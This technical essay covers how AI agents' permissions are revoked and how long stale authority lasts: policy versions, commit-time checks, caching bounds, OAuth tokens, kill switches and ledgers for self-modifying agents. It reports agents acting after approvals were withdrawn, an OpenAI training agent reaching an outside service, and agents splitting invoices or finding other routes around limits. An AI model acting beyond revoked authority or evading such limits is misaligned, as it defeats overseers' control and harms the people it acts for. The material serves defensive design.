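If every new policy version cancelled every approval, a new rule about travel expenses would stop the company's invoice payments. Santos-Grueiro observed this problem in a test where an approval covered one exact version of a support ticket. A change to a field that the agent had never read caused four refusals with one model and three with each of the other four. In another test, approvals limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine harmless actions that broader, service-wide counters had blocked. A new policy version should therefore trigger a fresh evaluation of existing approvals. Under version 8, an approval for $1,500 would pass and the one for $6,000 would fail.

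Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval from an allowance, which is the controller's permission to proceed. In their example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. Before payment, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval stays in the record, but the allowance ends and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. The controller stores every input to the decision and ends the allowance if any of them changes, but unrelated events do not affect it.

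An allowance that has ended does not resume if the old value returns. If the limit went back to $10,000 at 14:05, the $6,000 payment would still need a new decision. That seems right, since the decision takes little time and the company may have had a reason to lower the limit for those five minutes.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. Their controller held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. They compared it with a system designed never to recheck an approval, so the result doesn't show that their controller is better than a simple check at the commit point.

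### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro proposes a precise rule for that check, which he calls commit-time authorization. A service may carry out an action only if it finds at least one complete and current justification for that exact action:

CTA(x, C) = there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J)

Here x is the current state together with the requested action, and C is the set of justifications available for it. A justification J is valid if it has five parts:

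- a live grant that names the exact action
- current values for the facts the grant depended on
- completion of any earlier steps it required
- a match between the action requested and the action authorised
- a task or branch that nobody has cancelled

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Somebody then edits the ticket, making it version 8, and an approver gives approval 4 for version 8 but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live and the ticket is at version 8, so a program that checks these facts separately would permit the change, although no live approval covers version 8.

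The service must also make the check and carry out the action in one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction. Otherwise somebody could withdraw the approval in between. This is difficult when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permission that the approval service issues for the exact action, with a policy version and an expiry time. The reservation can outlast a revocation. If it is valid for τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the action can occur up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issues it. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds, which counts towards the manager's exposure window. Very short reservations can expire before anyone uses them. In one test with sixteen workers sharing a program, almost no action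 finished within 100 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own program, on cloud machines, raised the share to about 96 per cent.

Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents notice for themselves when an approval or its conditions change. Five models each worked on 18 synthetic tasks. The prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and conditions for it still held. During a task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on. The agent had either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised action.

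| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The figures for Fable exclude runs where its provider refused a request. Without a signal, agents had no way to discover some of the changes, so the first column partly reflects the design of the test. The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

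A notice cannot help if the model has no turn to act on it. The approval feature in LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows a person the proposed action and carries it out once they agree, without rechecking the facts. In 23 runs where the facts changed between proposal and execution, the unprotected software made all 28 proposed changes without authority. Santos-Grueiro's added check blocked all 28 in the matching protected runs.

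An agent may be able to continue its task after an action is refused. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to a live system in all 12 runs where the owner had secretly revoked the approval and the publishing service did not check it. In the 12 runs where the service did check, they never published to the live system. In 11 of those runs, they instead published to a test system, which they had separate approval to use and which their instructions named as the alternative.

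The protected services in the main study made no unauthorised changes, but this result was guaranteed because they applied the same rule that the study used to label changes as unauthorised. The test would therefore not have revealed a badly written rule. The timing results are more informative. The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

The paper's proofs assume that the policy stays fixed, so they do not cover the move from version 7 to version 8. *Sintr* handles such a change when the policy and the data share a database. It treats every write as also reading the policy that governs it, and checks the write against the latest policy version available when it commits. If a policy change conflicts with a write that has just committed, the database aborts the policy change. Each write then falls clearly before or after the new version.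 A payment through an outside bank can't share a database transaction with the company's policy, so the company would still need something like a short reservation.

### Putting a version into force

An administrator can prevent many wrong refusals by testing a policy version before releasing it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* introduces the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that enforces policies on agents' tool calls. A tutorial for the toolkit, Microsoft's *Policy Versioning*, shows how an edit can go wrong. Under version 1, sending an email and transferring funds both require a person's approval. The legal department wants email blocked outright. Somebody edits the email rule, accidentally makes the same edit to the transfer rule, and raises the priority of a third rule, which blocks writing files.

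A comparison of the two texts lists every edit, but the accidental one looks like a routine rewording. The tutorial then runs the same five tool requests through both versions. The results for email and transfers change from "escalate" to "deny". The team had listed only the email change as expected, so the program reports the transfer change as a regression, and the team fixes it before release.

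The accident was easy to cause because the tutorial's program identifies an escalation by the words "requires human approval" in a rule's message. A separate field for the outcome would be safer. The tests also supply each tool's name but no arguments. The purchasing company's two policy versions differ only in the amount they allow, so the company would need test requests that include amounts.

Its decision records can supply those requests. Suppose last month's log contains 900 payment requests, 28 of them for more than $2,000 and up to $10,000. Replaying the log with the facts recorded at the time should produce exactly 28 new denials and no new approvals. *VeriWeave Govern* recommends inspecting such a "decision diff" before activating a version, with the changed requests grouped as newly allowed, newly sent for review or newly denied. A replay cannot show what the agent would have done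 after a denial, such as splitting a $6,000 invoice into three $2,000 payments.

A replay also cannot test a request that nobody has made. Cedar, an open-source policy language developed at Amazon, supports a more complete comparison. An analysis tool translates both versions into logical formulas, and a solver searches for any request that one allows and the other denies. The company could use this to check that version 8 permits nothing that version 7 forbids. The analysis does not check the facts that the rules depend on. Santos-Grueiro reproduced 30 test decisions in Cedar and noted that the surrounding program still has to supply those facts and the service still has to enforce the decision.

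After these tests, the company can release the version in stages. In shadow mode, the new version evaluates live requests and logs its answers while the old version still decides. This is a good way to introduce a wider permission, but a restriction in shadow mode protects nothing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before a limit is raised, but lets either of two officials lower one immediately, using controls that the signed policy already contains. The paper's reason is that a refusal creates no new security risk. A refusal can still create a business risk, such as an unpaid supplier, and the model tracks how restrictions affect availability.

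If several servers hold the policy, the company also has to define when a new version takes effect. In *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026), the old version stays in force until more than half of the servers, such as three out of five, report that they have applied the new one. This gives the change a definite starting point, but in the five-server case even an urgent restriction can't take effect until the third server reports.

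### Rollback and epochs

Suppose version 8 contains a mistake and the company wants the text of version 7 back. If an administrator reactivates version 7 itself, credentials and approvals issued under it may become valid again. Restoring the permissions database carries a similar risk, because a backup from 14:20 does not contain the revocation at 14:30 and would bring back the agent's grant.

Many agent frameworks also save snapshots so that an agent can resume after a crash. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an employee who restores an agent to the moment after someone approved an action, then directs it to do something else with the credentials it had obtained. In the paper's tests of crash recovery, all 10 restored agents repeated an action they had already completed, compared with none of 10 without a restore. A payment service might not recognise the repeat, because the restored agent can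 generate a new reference number for it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) adds that systems that check actions against policy also rely on how a framework saves and resumes its state. The list of used approvals should therefore be stored where restoring a snapshot cannot change it.

A company can restore an old policy's text without restoring the credentials and approvals issued under it by using an epoch, a counter that only rises. Suppose version 7 ran under epoch 41 and version 8 under epoch 42. To go back, the company publishes the text of version 7 as version 9, under epoch 43, and its services reject any credential or approval from an earlier epoch. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* requires this procedure and explains why nobody should reuse an old epoch. Services that accept only the newest epoch would reject a policy published under epoch 41, and lowering their minimum to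 41 would readmit everything the company had revoked since. A hash of the policy's text cannot replace the epoch, because versions 7 and 9 would have the same hash.

An epoch does not correct the policy text. If version 7 contained a permission that the company removed for good reason in version 8, version 9 will grant it again. The company should also run the decision diff before a rollback, because the diff would list the affected requests as newly allowed.

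The problem is harder with agents that rewrite their own software, because several descendants of one agent can be running at once. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that successors can duplicate a budget, much as the two purchasing agents did in Zhou and Zhang's example. If an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors and each inherits the full grant, together they can spend 200.

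In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a ledger outside the agents' control records each generation of the software. A generation's identity includes a hash of its code and configuration, its parent and a new sequence number, so restoring identical code still creates a new generation. The ledger applies the following rules:

- **Replacement:** one transaction activates the successor and fences off its predecessor, so the two never hold the authority together.
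- **Forking:** the children divide whatever budget the parent has left, and the parent loses its authority.
- **Rollback:** the old code returns as a new generation that needs fresh authorization, and money already spent remains spent.
- **Revocation:** the ledger adds the revoked ancestor to a permanent list.

To apply the last rule, the ledger gives each generation g a set A(g) containing markers for itself and all its ancestors. g may act only if A(g) contains no marker from Cut, the list of revoked markers. A descendant that was offline during the revocation doesn't need to be notified, because the ledger will refuse its next action. The descendant can regain authority only through a new grant from an independent source, not through the old grant under a new name.

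Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should deny, and it decided all of them correctly. They compared it with simplified versions of other rules. A rule that let an agent keep its authority until its session ended allowed every case, so it decided 14 correctly. One that required new authorization after any code change denied every case, so it decided 18 correctly. One that checked each successor separately against its parent's limit decided 29 correctly but missed cases such as the duplicated budget. Zhu and Wang also stopped the program at 16 points during a replacement, and exactly one generation was active after each restart.

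The researchers who built the prototype also designed these cases, and the prototype did not verify who was sending it commands. The protocol also protects only actions that pass through the ledger's checks. If a new generation of the purchasing agent found another route to the company's bank account, the ledger could not block the payment.

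## Where permissions are checked and how stale the answer can be

The purchasing company puts policy version 8 into force at 14:00:00, but payments server B doesn't load it until 14:00:17 and pays a $4,000 invoice before then. Any system that spreads its checks over several machines has some delay like this. The delay depends on how policy changes reach the enforcement points and how long each point keeps reusing an earlier answer.

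### How a change reaches an enforcement point

In the simplest arrangement, the enforcement point caches nothing and checks every request with a central decision point, so a revocation takes effect at the agent's next call. Cerbos' *The kill switch that never got pressed* recommends this for agents because withdrawing a task's authority then stops the agent at any stage of the task. The reasoning holds, though Cerbos sells authorization software and so has an interest in the advice. The drawbacks are that every call needs a network trip and the decision point must be running whenever any agent is working.

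Alternatively, each server can download the policy at regular intervals and check permissions locally, as payments server B does. These checks are quick, and the server keeps working when the central service is down. But after a change, the server can keep applying the old policy for up to one interval. Shorter intervals mean more traffic: a thousand servers that poll every 20 seconds send 50 requests a second, nearly all of which return no changes.

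The central service can also push each change to the servers as soon as an administrator publishes it. The update usually arrives in a fraction of a second, but it can get lost, and a server that has lost its connection may be unable to distinguish this from a period without policy changes. A push therefore needs a fallback. The servers can also keep downloading the policy at intervals, or they can use a lease, which makes a server's copy valid for, say, 60 seconds unless the central service renews it. If the lease expires, the server stops allowing requests. With a lease, a server usually stops using an old policy when the push arrives, and at the latest when the lease expires.

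### The basic bound on the exposure window

Let D be the longest time a change can take to reach the decision point. Once D seconds have passed since the order, every new answer follows the new policy. But the decision point may have given an answer under the old policy a moment earlier, and an enforcement point may have saved it. If enforcement points discard saved answers after A seconds, the last outdated answer disappears A seconds later. So

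exposure window ≤ D + A

Suppose the company's enforcement points save answers for 30 seconds, including "this agent may pay invoices of up to $10,000". Server B checks for a new policy at least every 20 seconds, so its exposure window is at most 50 seconds, ignoring download time. That afternoon, the server gives its last answer under version 7 at 14:00:16, and the enforcement point reuses that answer until 14:00:46. Without knowing those times in advance, the manager could still have worked out that the old limit would no longer apply by 14:00:50.

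An agent that makes r calls a second can make at most about r × (D + A) late calls. The figures below are for an agent that makes one call a second.

| Arrangement | Delivery delay (D) | Age of saved answers (A) | Exposure window | Late calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central check, nothing saved | Under 1 second | 0 | Under 1 second | 1 at most |
| Central check, answers saved | Under 1 second | 35 seconds | About 35 seconds | About 35 |
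| Download every 20 seconds, answers saved | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 |
| Download every hour, nothing saved | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| Policy read only when the agent starts | No maximum | 0 | No maximum | No maximum |

If each of 50 late calls paid a $10,000 invoice, the company would spend $500,000 under a limit it had already withdrawn. Sub-agents raise the total because r must include calls from every agent that relies on the same permission.

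The bound holds only if a saved answer expires a fixed time after the decision point gave it. Many caches instead restart the timer with each use, so an agent that makes one call a second would keep its old permission indefinitely. Delays also add up along a chain of copies. If the decision point works from a supplier list that it refreshes every five minutes, removing a supplier can take five minutes longer than changing a rule. D has a maximum only if a server stops using a policy it can no longer refresh. Open Policy Agent, as described earlier, keeps using the old bundle when it cannot verify a new one, so an engineer who relies on the 20-second interval has to handle that case separately.

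D + A also covers only the checks. An outside service may accept a token without consulting the company, and a service may still carry out work it has already accepted.

Designers accept these delays because saving answers reduces the number of checks. An agent that asks the same question every second needs one check instead of 30 if it saves each answer for 30 seconds. The company could also set different periods for different actions. It could save answers about reading accounts for several minutes and save none about payments, which are far rarer and do more harm when they go wrong. Server B's window for payments would then fall from 50 seconds to 20.

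### When two servers apply different versions

Suppose the company also has a payments server A, which loads version 8 at 14:00:03. For the next 14 seconds, a $4,000 payment fails at server A and succeeds at server B. Each of the agent's requests goes to one of the two servers at random, with equal probability, and like most programs the agent retries after a failure. With three retries, the chance that at least one of the four attempts reaches server B is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 per cent. The agent can therefore exceed the new limit without intending to evade it, and in practice the old limit applies until the slowest server loads version 8.

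When servers apply different policy versions, an agent can sometimes do something that neither version permits. For example, an old policy might let an agent add suppliers but require a person to approve any payment to a recently added one. The new policy forbids the agent to add suppliers, so its author drops the approval requirement. While one server still applies the old policy and another applies the new one, the agent can add a supplier through the first and pay it through the second without a person's approval.

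For a planned change, the company can avoid most of this by sending out version 8 at 13:55 with an instruction to apply it from 14:00:00. Servers that have received it then switch together, within the error of their clocks. An urgent revocation leaves no time for that. A more general remedy is to attach a minimum version to requests. When server A refuses the payment, its response includes the version number, 8, and the program that runs the agent adds "version 8 or later" to every later request. Server B, which still has version 7, must then fetch the update or refuse. The program should add the number rather than the model, which could leave it out. A sub-agent that has never contacted server A would not have the number, so this method works best if all the agents' requests pass through one gateway that records the highest version number it has received.

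### New content under an old permission

*Zanzibar* (Pang et al., 2019) describes a related ordering problem in the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. In one example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If a server checks Bob's next request against a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read material added after he lost access. The paper calls this the "new enemy" problem.

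A delay of a few seconds can do harm because Bob could read material added after the restriction, as in the database example from *ACGreGate*, and not only what he could already read a minute ago. Similarly, the purchasing company's agent could read a confidential bid if the manager revoked its access to a folder of contracts and then saved the bid there before the revocation took effect.

Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens, which the paper calls zookies. When Charlie saves the new material, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may do so, and Zanzibar returns a token that encodes a time. The service stores the token with that version of the document. When Bob later tries to open it, the service sends the token along with its question, and Zanzibar has to use a copy of the permissions at least as recent as the token. The times therefore satisfy

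time of Bob's removal < time in the token ≤ time of the permissions used

so the check must take the removal into account. The first inequality depends on trustworthy timestamps across data centres. Zanzibar gets them from Spanner, a Google database that allows for the known error of its clocks, so that a change which begins after another has finished always gets a later timestamp.

Most checks stay fast with this design. If nobody has edited a document for an hour, its token is an hour old, and a nearby copy of the permissions is almost certainly recent enough. Pang and colleagues found that servers within the region could usually answer requests with tokens more than ten seconds old, while requests with newer tokens often had to go to another region. However, the token does not set a deadline for revocation. Bob may still be able to open the old version of the document for a short time,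 so the company would need both tokens and a limit on the age of saved answers. Each service also has to store and send the tokens correctly.

Tokens would suit the purchasing agent's files better than its payments. A payment made after the agent's permission is revoked does the same harm whether the invoice is old or new, so the payment service should check the latest policy.

### OpenAI's Control Room

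Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026, is a large working example of a central check with saved answers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system for tracking and stopping the model workloads on its research infrastructure, including agents that run during training and evaluation. It has three parts. The workload is the program a researcher starts, such as a training experiment. The inference engine is the software that runs a model and produces its output. The Control Room service keeps a list of jobs and decides whether each may continue.

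ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The workload registers with Control Room, naming an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The workload attaches this identifier to each request for model output.
4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces the output if the answer is yes.
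5. A person or a monitoring system sends an order to stop the job, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. At the next check, Control Room denies the request and the engine refuses to produce more output.

In this system, the engine is the enforcement point and Control Room is the decision point. The order applies to the identifier, so it stops the job on every engine and with every model the job uses. The engines can keep serving other jobs.

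OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write and run the workload code, which is decentralised and changes often. There are far fewer ways to reach a model, and OpenAI deploys them more uniformly. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that an experiment with a bug that stops it handling a shutdown instruction is still subject to the check, unless it uses an engine that doesn't query Control Room. OpenAI says it searches continuously for engines that lack the check or have it switched off.

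The engines use saved authorisations to cope with the volume of requests instead of waiting for a fresh answer each time, which causes the delay. NDTV quotes OpenAI's definition, under which at most 35 seconds pass between Control Room receiving the stop order and the job being unable to progress further. An agent that makes one call a second could make about 35 more calls in that time, and a training job with a thousand such agents could make 35,000. OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero. It could do so by pushing each stop order to the engines and letting saved authorisations expire as a fallback, although a lost message would still leave the longer delay.

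Control Room cuts off only the job's access to the model. The workload code keeps running, and so does anything it has already started. If the purchasing agent ran under such a system, the program around it could still carry out a payment that the model had proposed before the stop. The agent's credentials would remain valid, and the export would still be in the queue for 02:00. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses separate operational systems to take down the models it serves to customers.

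A stop order also applies to a whole job, so it could not have lowered the agent's limit from $10,000 to $2,000. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator choose how much to stop. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials involved. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

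All of Control Room's figures come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test results, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no count of the false alerts that led to a stop. The design is credible because it uses well-understood parts, but the 35-second figure is OpenAI's own specification. An outside evaluator could test it by sending stop orders at random moments under heavy load and recording the last output each job received.

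### The time before anyone gives the order

The exposure window begins when somebody orders a revocation, but most of the delay in a real incident can come before that. In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached an outside chatbot service. Diario TI reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

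The full time available to an agent that misbehaves is therefore

detection time + decision time + exposure window

In the September case, that came to roughly 2 hours and 45 minutes. An agent making one call a second would have made about 9,900 calls in that time. If the alert had immediately triggered a stop with a 35-second limit, the total would have been 15 minutes and 35 seconds, or 935 calls. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would have prevented only 35 of those calls. A company that wants to contain its agents faster should first look at how long its people take to decide.

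A deadline helps only if somebody enforces it. Early that September, The Next Web (2026) reported that automated alerts at OpenAI went to researchers and security engineers, who were supposed to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The run continued for five times that long. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, which would eliminate most of the decision time but would also stop legitimate work whenever the monitor was wrong.

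Pausing first and deciding afterwards is a good compromise where a pause does little damage. A training run paused for an hour loses only that hour. The purchasing agent can also wait while the manager reads an alert, except perhaps when an invoice is due that day. Pausing an agent halfway through moving a database might leave the database unusable, so the agent's owner should decide beforehand at which points it can safely pause.

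### Running sessions of coding agents

Coding agents often run on a developer's own computer, where the enforcement point is part of the agent program. Companies control them through managed settings, rules that an administrator sets and the developer cannot override. A rule might forbid the agent from running a certain command or reading files that contain passwords. Products differ considerably in how quickly a changed rule reaches a session that is already open.

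According to Anthropic's documentation from early 2026, Claude Code can fetch settings from Anthropic's servers when it starts and then check for changes every hour. Most changes apply without a restart. If an administrator forbids a command just after a check, a running session may therefore take up to an hour to comply, enough time for an agent making one call a second to make 3,600 calls. According to OpenAI's documentation from the same period, a company can distribute Codex settings to its Macs with device-management software, but Codex reads a changed setting only the next time it starts. A session left open over a weekend would keep the old rules until Monday, even if the new file reached the computer immediately.

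The two products also show why a company should ask what happens if the settings are unavailable at start-up. When Claude Code could not fetch its settings, it used a saved copy if it had one. On a first launch with no saved copy, it ran without the managed rules unless the administrator had set it to exit instead.

Both companies revise these products often, so an administrator should measure the delay in the installed version. To do this, the administrator can forbid a harmless command, leave a session open that tries it once a minute, and note when the first refusal occurs. An hourly check is too slow for an urgent restriction, and waiting for a restart is worse. The administrator can close the running sessions remotely, and should also withdraw access at the service the agent uses, such as the code repository, because the developer's computer does not control access there.

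### When the decision point cannot be reached

An enforcement point that gets no answer must either refuse the request (failing closed) or let it through (failing open).

Control Room fails closed. If the service stops working, because of a fault or an attack, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. According to Diario TI, this rule already applied to every research job with a frontier model when OpenAI announced the system, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule prevents anyone from escaping a stop order by attacking the service that issues it. However, it also means that one fault can halt all of the company's research inference, and it gives anyone who wants to disrupt the research an obvious target. Long or frequent outages would also tempt engineers to build a way around the check.

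Failing open keeps agents working during an outage, but a revocation then takes effect only if the decision service is running. Suppose the service is available 99.9 per cent of the time, or down for almost nine hours a year. An agent that makes one call a second around the clock would make about 31,500 calls in those hours. If the system fails closed, the company loses the work those calls would have done. If it fails open, all of them go through unchecked, and a revocation ordered at the start of an outage has no effect until the outage ends.

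Whether that matters depends on what the calls can do. OpenAI itself accepts outdated answers in another system, which tracks customers' use of credits. According to the summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the system can approve a request before it has processed the latest change to the customer's balance. A customer may briefly spend more than they have, and OpenAI refunds the excess. That is sensible for a small sum of the company's own money, but a supplier who has received a wrong payment may not return it.

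Between the two extremes, an enforcement point can go on using its saved answers for a limited period and then refuse. If that period is G seconds, counted from when the decision point gave the answer, and G is longer than the usual age limit A, the exposure window during an outage is at most D + G. The purchasing company could choose a different G for each kind of action:

| Action | While the decision point is unreachable | Main cost |
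|---|---|---|
| Read purchasing accounts | Reuse a saved answer for up to 10 minutes | A revoked agent may read for about 10 minutes more |
| Pay an invoice | Refuse | Some suppliers receive their money late |
| Export data at 02:00 | Wait and ask again every few minutes | The export may be late the next morning |

The enforcement point should also tell the agent whether an action was blocked because the policy forbids it or because the decision point didn't respond. An agent that receives only "denied" for a permitted payment may give up or look for another way to pay. If it learns that the decision point is temporarily unavailable, it can leave the invoice in the list and try again later, when the check will use the policy in force at that time.

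## Credentials that remain valid after the permission is withdrawn

By 14:30:50 at the latest, the purchasing company's enforcement points refuse any payment that relies on the revoked grant. But the agent still has the access token it received at 14:20, and the payment service belongs to another organisation. A script or sub-agent with a copy of the token could bypass the company's checks by sending a payment request directly to that service. Whether the payment succeeds then depends on how the service checks the token.

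### Tokens that a service looks up and tokens it verifies alone

Some tokens are handles, long random strings that don't themselves contain any permissions. A service that receives one has to look up what it permits with the authorization server, the program that issued it. If somebody has revoked the token, the lookup shows that it is no longer valid.

A self-contained token includes the permission in its text, for example that the purchasing agent may make payments until 15:20. The authorization server signs this text with a private key. Any service with the matching public key can verify the signature and read the text without contacting the server. Revoking the permission changes a record at the authorization server but not the token's text or signature, so a service that never checks the record will accept the token until 15:20.

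A self-contained token can remain valid after the permission behind it is withdrawn. Companies accept this risk because a service can verify the token's signature in a fraction of a millisecond, even when the authorization server is down. A service can also check with the authorization server whether the token has been revoked, and services that handle payments probably should.

### How OAuth revokes and checks a token

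An OAuth authorization server often issues two tokens together. The agent presents the access token, which usually expires within minutes or hours, to services. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent sends it only to the authorization server to get a new access token. An agent can therefore keep working all week even if each access token lasts only an hour.

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out how a client, which here is the program that runs the agent, can revoke a token:

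1. The client sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address, along with its own credentials.
2. The server verifies those credentials and checks that it issued the token to this client.
3. The server invalidates the token. It may also invalidate related tokens and the grant behind them.
4. The server replies with status code 200. If it replies with 503 instead, the client must assume that the token still exists, and may try again later.

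The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that can revoke both should invalidate a grant's access tokens when it revokes the refresh token. It doesn't have to revoke the refresh token when it revokes an access token, so the client might use the refresh token to obtain another access token. Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* documents a command that revokes every refresh token an AI gateway has issued for one client, but access tokens already issued may keep working until they expire, "typically minutes" later.

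A 200 reply to a revocation request does not prove that the token was revoked, because the server also sends a 200 for an invalid token. A client that submits a truncated copy of a token will get a 200 while the real token continues to work. Lodderstedt and colleagues add that, in practice, an invalidation may reach some servers later than others.

The standard's revocation procedure is designed for clients that no longer need a token, for instance because the user has logged out. The standard doesn't present it as a defence against stolen tokens. The manager can't rely on the purchasing agent's own program to request revocation, so an administrator has to revoke the grant at the authorization server. The standard allows this but doesn't specify how to do it.

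*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard for this lookup. The payment service sends the token to the authorization server with its own credentials. The server must make every check that applies, such as whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether this service may accept it. Its reply has a field called "active". If the field is true, the reply may also list what the token permits and when it expires. If it is false, the reply should contain nothing else, so the payment service can't distinguish a revoked token from one it isn't allowed to ask about.

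The service may save the reply, which delays the effect of a withdrawal in the same way as any other saved answer. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services save no replies.

### The token issued at 14:20

The manager revokes the grant at 14:30, when the token has 50 minutes left. An agent that makes one call a second could make 3,000 more calls before it expires.

| How the payment service checks the token | Token stops working | Late calls at one a second |
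|---|---|---|
| Looks it up on every call | 14:30, at the next call | None, apart from a call already being processed |
| Looks it up and saves the reply for 5 minutes | 14:35 at the latest | Up to 300 |
| Verifies it alone | 15:20 | Up to 3,000 |
| Verifies it alone, and the refresh token still works | No fixed end | No maximum |

The agent can therefore keep using the token until 15:20 if the payment service verifies it without consulting another system and the agent can reach that service directly. The company can prevent direct access by keeping the token in its gateway, which attaches it to each payment. The agent then never has a copy, and the gateway's checks stop its payments within the 50 seconds calculated earlier.

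### Delays that add up

An authorization server can also rely on stale information when it issues a token. Suppose the company's server caches a grant's status for five minutes and last checked it at 14:29:59, one second before the manager revoked the grant. At 14:34:58 the agent requests a new token, and the server uses the cached status to issue one valid until 15:34:58. If the payment service exchanges tokens for its own 30-minute session credential, the agent can make the exchange at 15:34:57 and keep paying until 16:04:57. The revocation then takes almost 95 minutes to take full effect, even though no component has exceeded its own time limit.

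In general,

exposure window ≤ S + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

where S is the longest time the first issuer can rely on an outdated answer and each L is the lifetime of one credential in the chain. Here the sum is 5 + 60 + 30 = 95 minutes. The company can avoid most of this by requiring that no credential expire later than the one exchanged for it. The session would then end with the token at 15:34:58, and the maximum would be S + L₁, or 65 minutes.

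When an agent has separate paths to the same account, the exposure window is the longest of their delays, not the sum. Suppose the agent can reach the bank account through the gateway, which stops it within 50 seconds, or with a directly held token, which can last 65 minutes. The window is 65 minutes, and halving the gateway's delay would not change it.

### Ways to shorten the delay

| Method | Longest delay | Load | If the connection to the issuer fails |
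|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup on every call | Next call | One query per call | The service has to refuse or guess |
| Short lifetime | The token's lifetime | One renewal per agent per lifetime | Agents stop as their tokens expire |
| Revocation list | The time between downloads | One download per service per interval | The service has to refuse or use an old list |
| Push signal | Delivery time, if the message arrives | One message per revocation to each service | The token works until it expires |
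| Limit on uses | A number of calls, with no time limit | One renewal per batch of calls | Agents stop when they run out of uses |
| Heartbeat | About 40 seconds at typical settings | One short message to each agent every 10 seconds | The service can still check; agents that receive no heartbeat stop |

Shortening the token lifetime is the simplest change because services don't have to do anything new. A thousand agents need about one renewal every four seconds with one-hour tokens, and about 17 a second with one-minute tokens. However, with one-minute tokens, an authorization server outage of more than a minute would stop every agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours combining short-lived, narrow authority with a permanent identity record that marks each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. An administrator can then suspend an agent without deleting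 its history. The paper describes revocation as harder for agents than for departing employees, because the reasons for it include a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory and a cancelled workflow. Frequent renewals help because the authorization server can check for such changes each time.

A revocation list contains the tokens that the issuer has withdrawn before they expire. The issuer can remove each token once it expires, so shorter token lifetimes keep the list shorter.

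With push signals, the issuer notifies services of each revocation. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between organisations, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines events such as the end of a session. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has a similar feature called continuous access evaluation. The issuer and the service both have to support the signals, and the service has to act on them. A company with reliable signals may also be more willing to issue longer-lasting tokens, in which case a revoked token would work for longer if the message were lost.

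*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that holds an agent's private keys in secure hardware, one for each service, and subscribes to these signals from the company's identity provider. When an administrator revokes the agent in the identity provider, the component destroys the matching keys, and the agent can't obtain new tokens without them. The agent also needs the matching key to use each access token, so destroying the key should disable tokens it already has. A service that accepted tokens without checking for the key would lose that protection.

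### Limiting the number of uses

A credential can also expire after a set number of calls. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that this suits fast agents. If a credential is good for n calls, a revoked agent can make at most n more, however fast it works, before it has to request a new credential and the issuer refuses. Parakhin compared the average number of unauthorised calls under this method and three others in simulations that measure time in abstract units called ticks.

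| Simulation | Push signal | Periodic check | Expiry | Limit on uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent making 100 calls a tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Ten slower agents linked by delegation | 15 | 35 | 30 | 32 |
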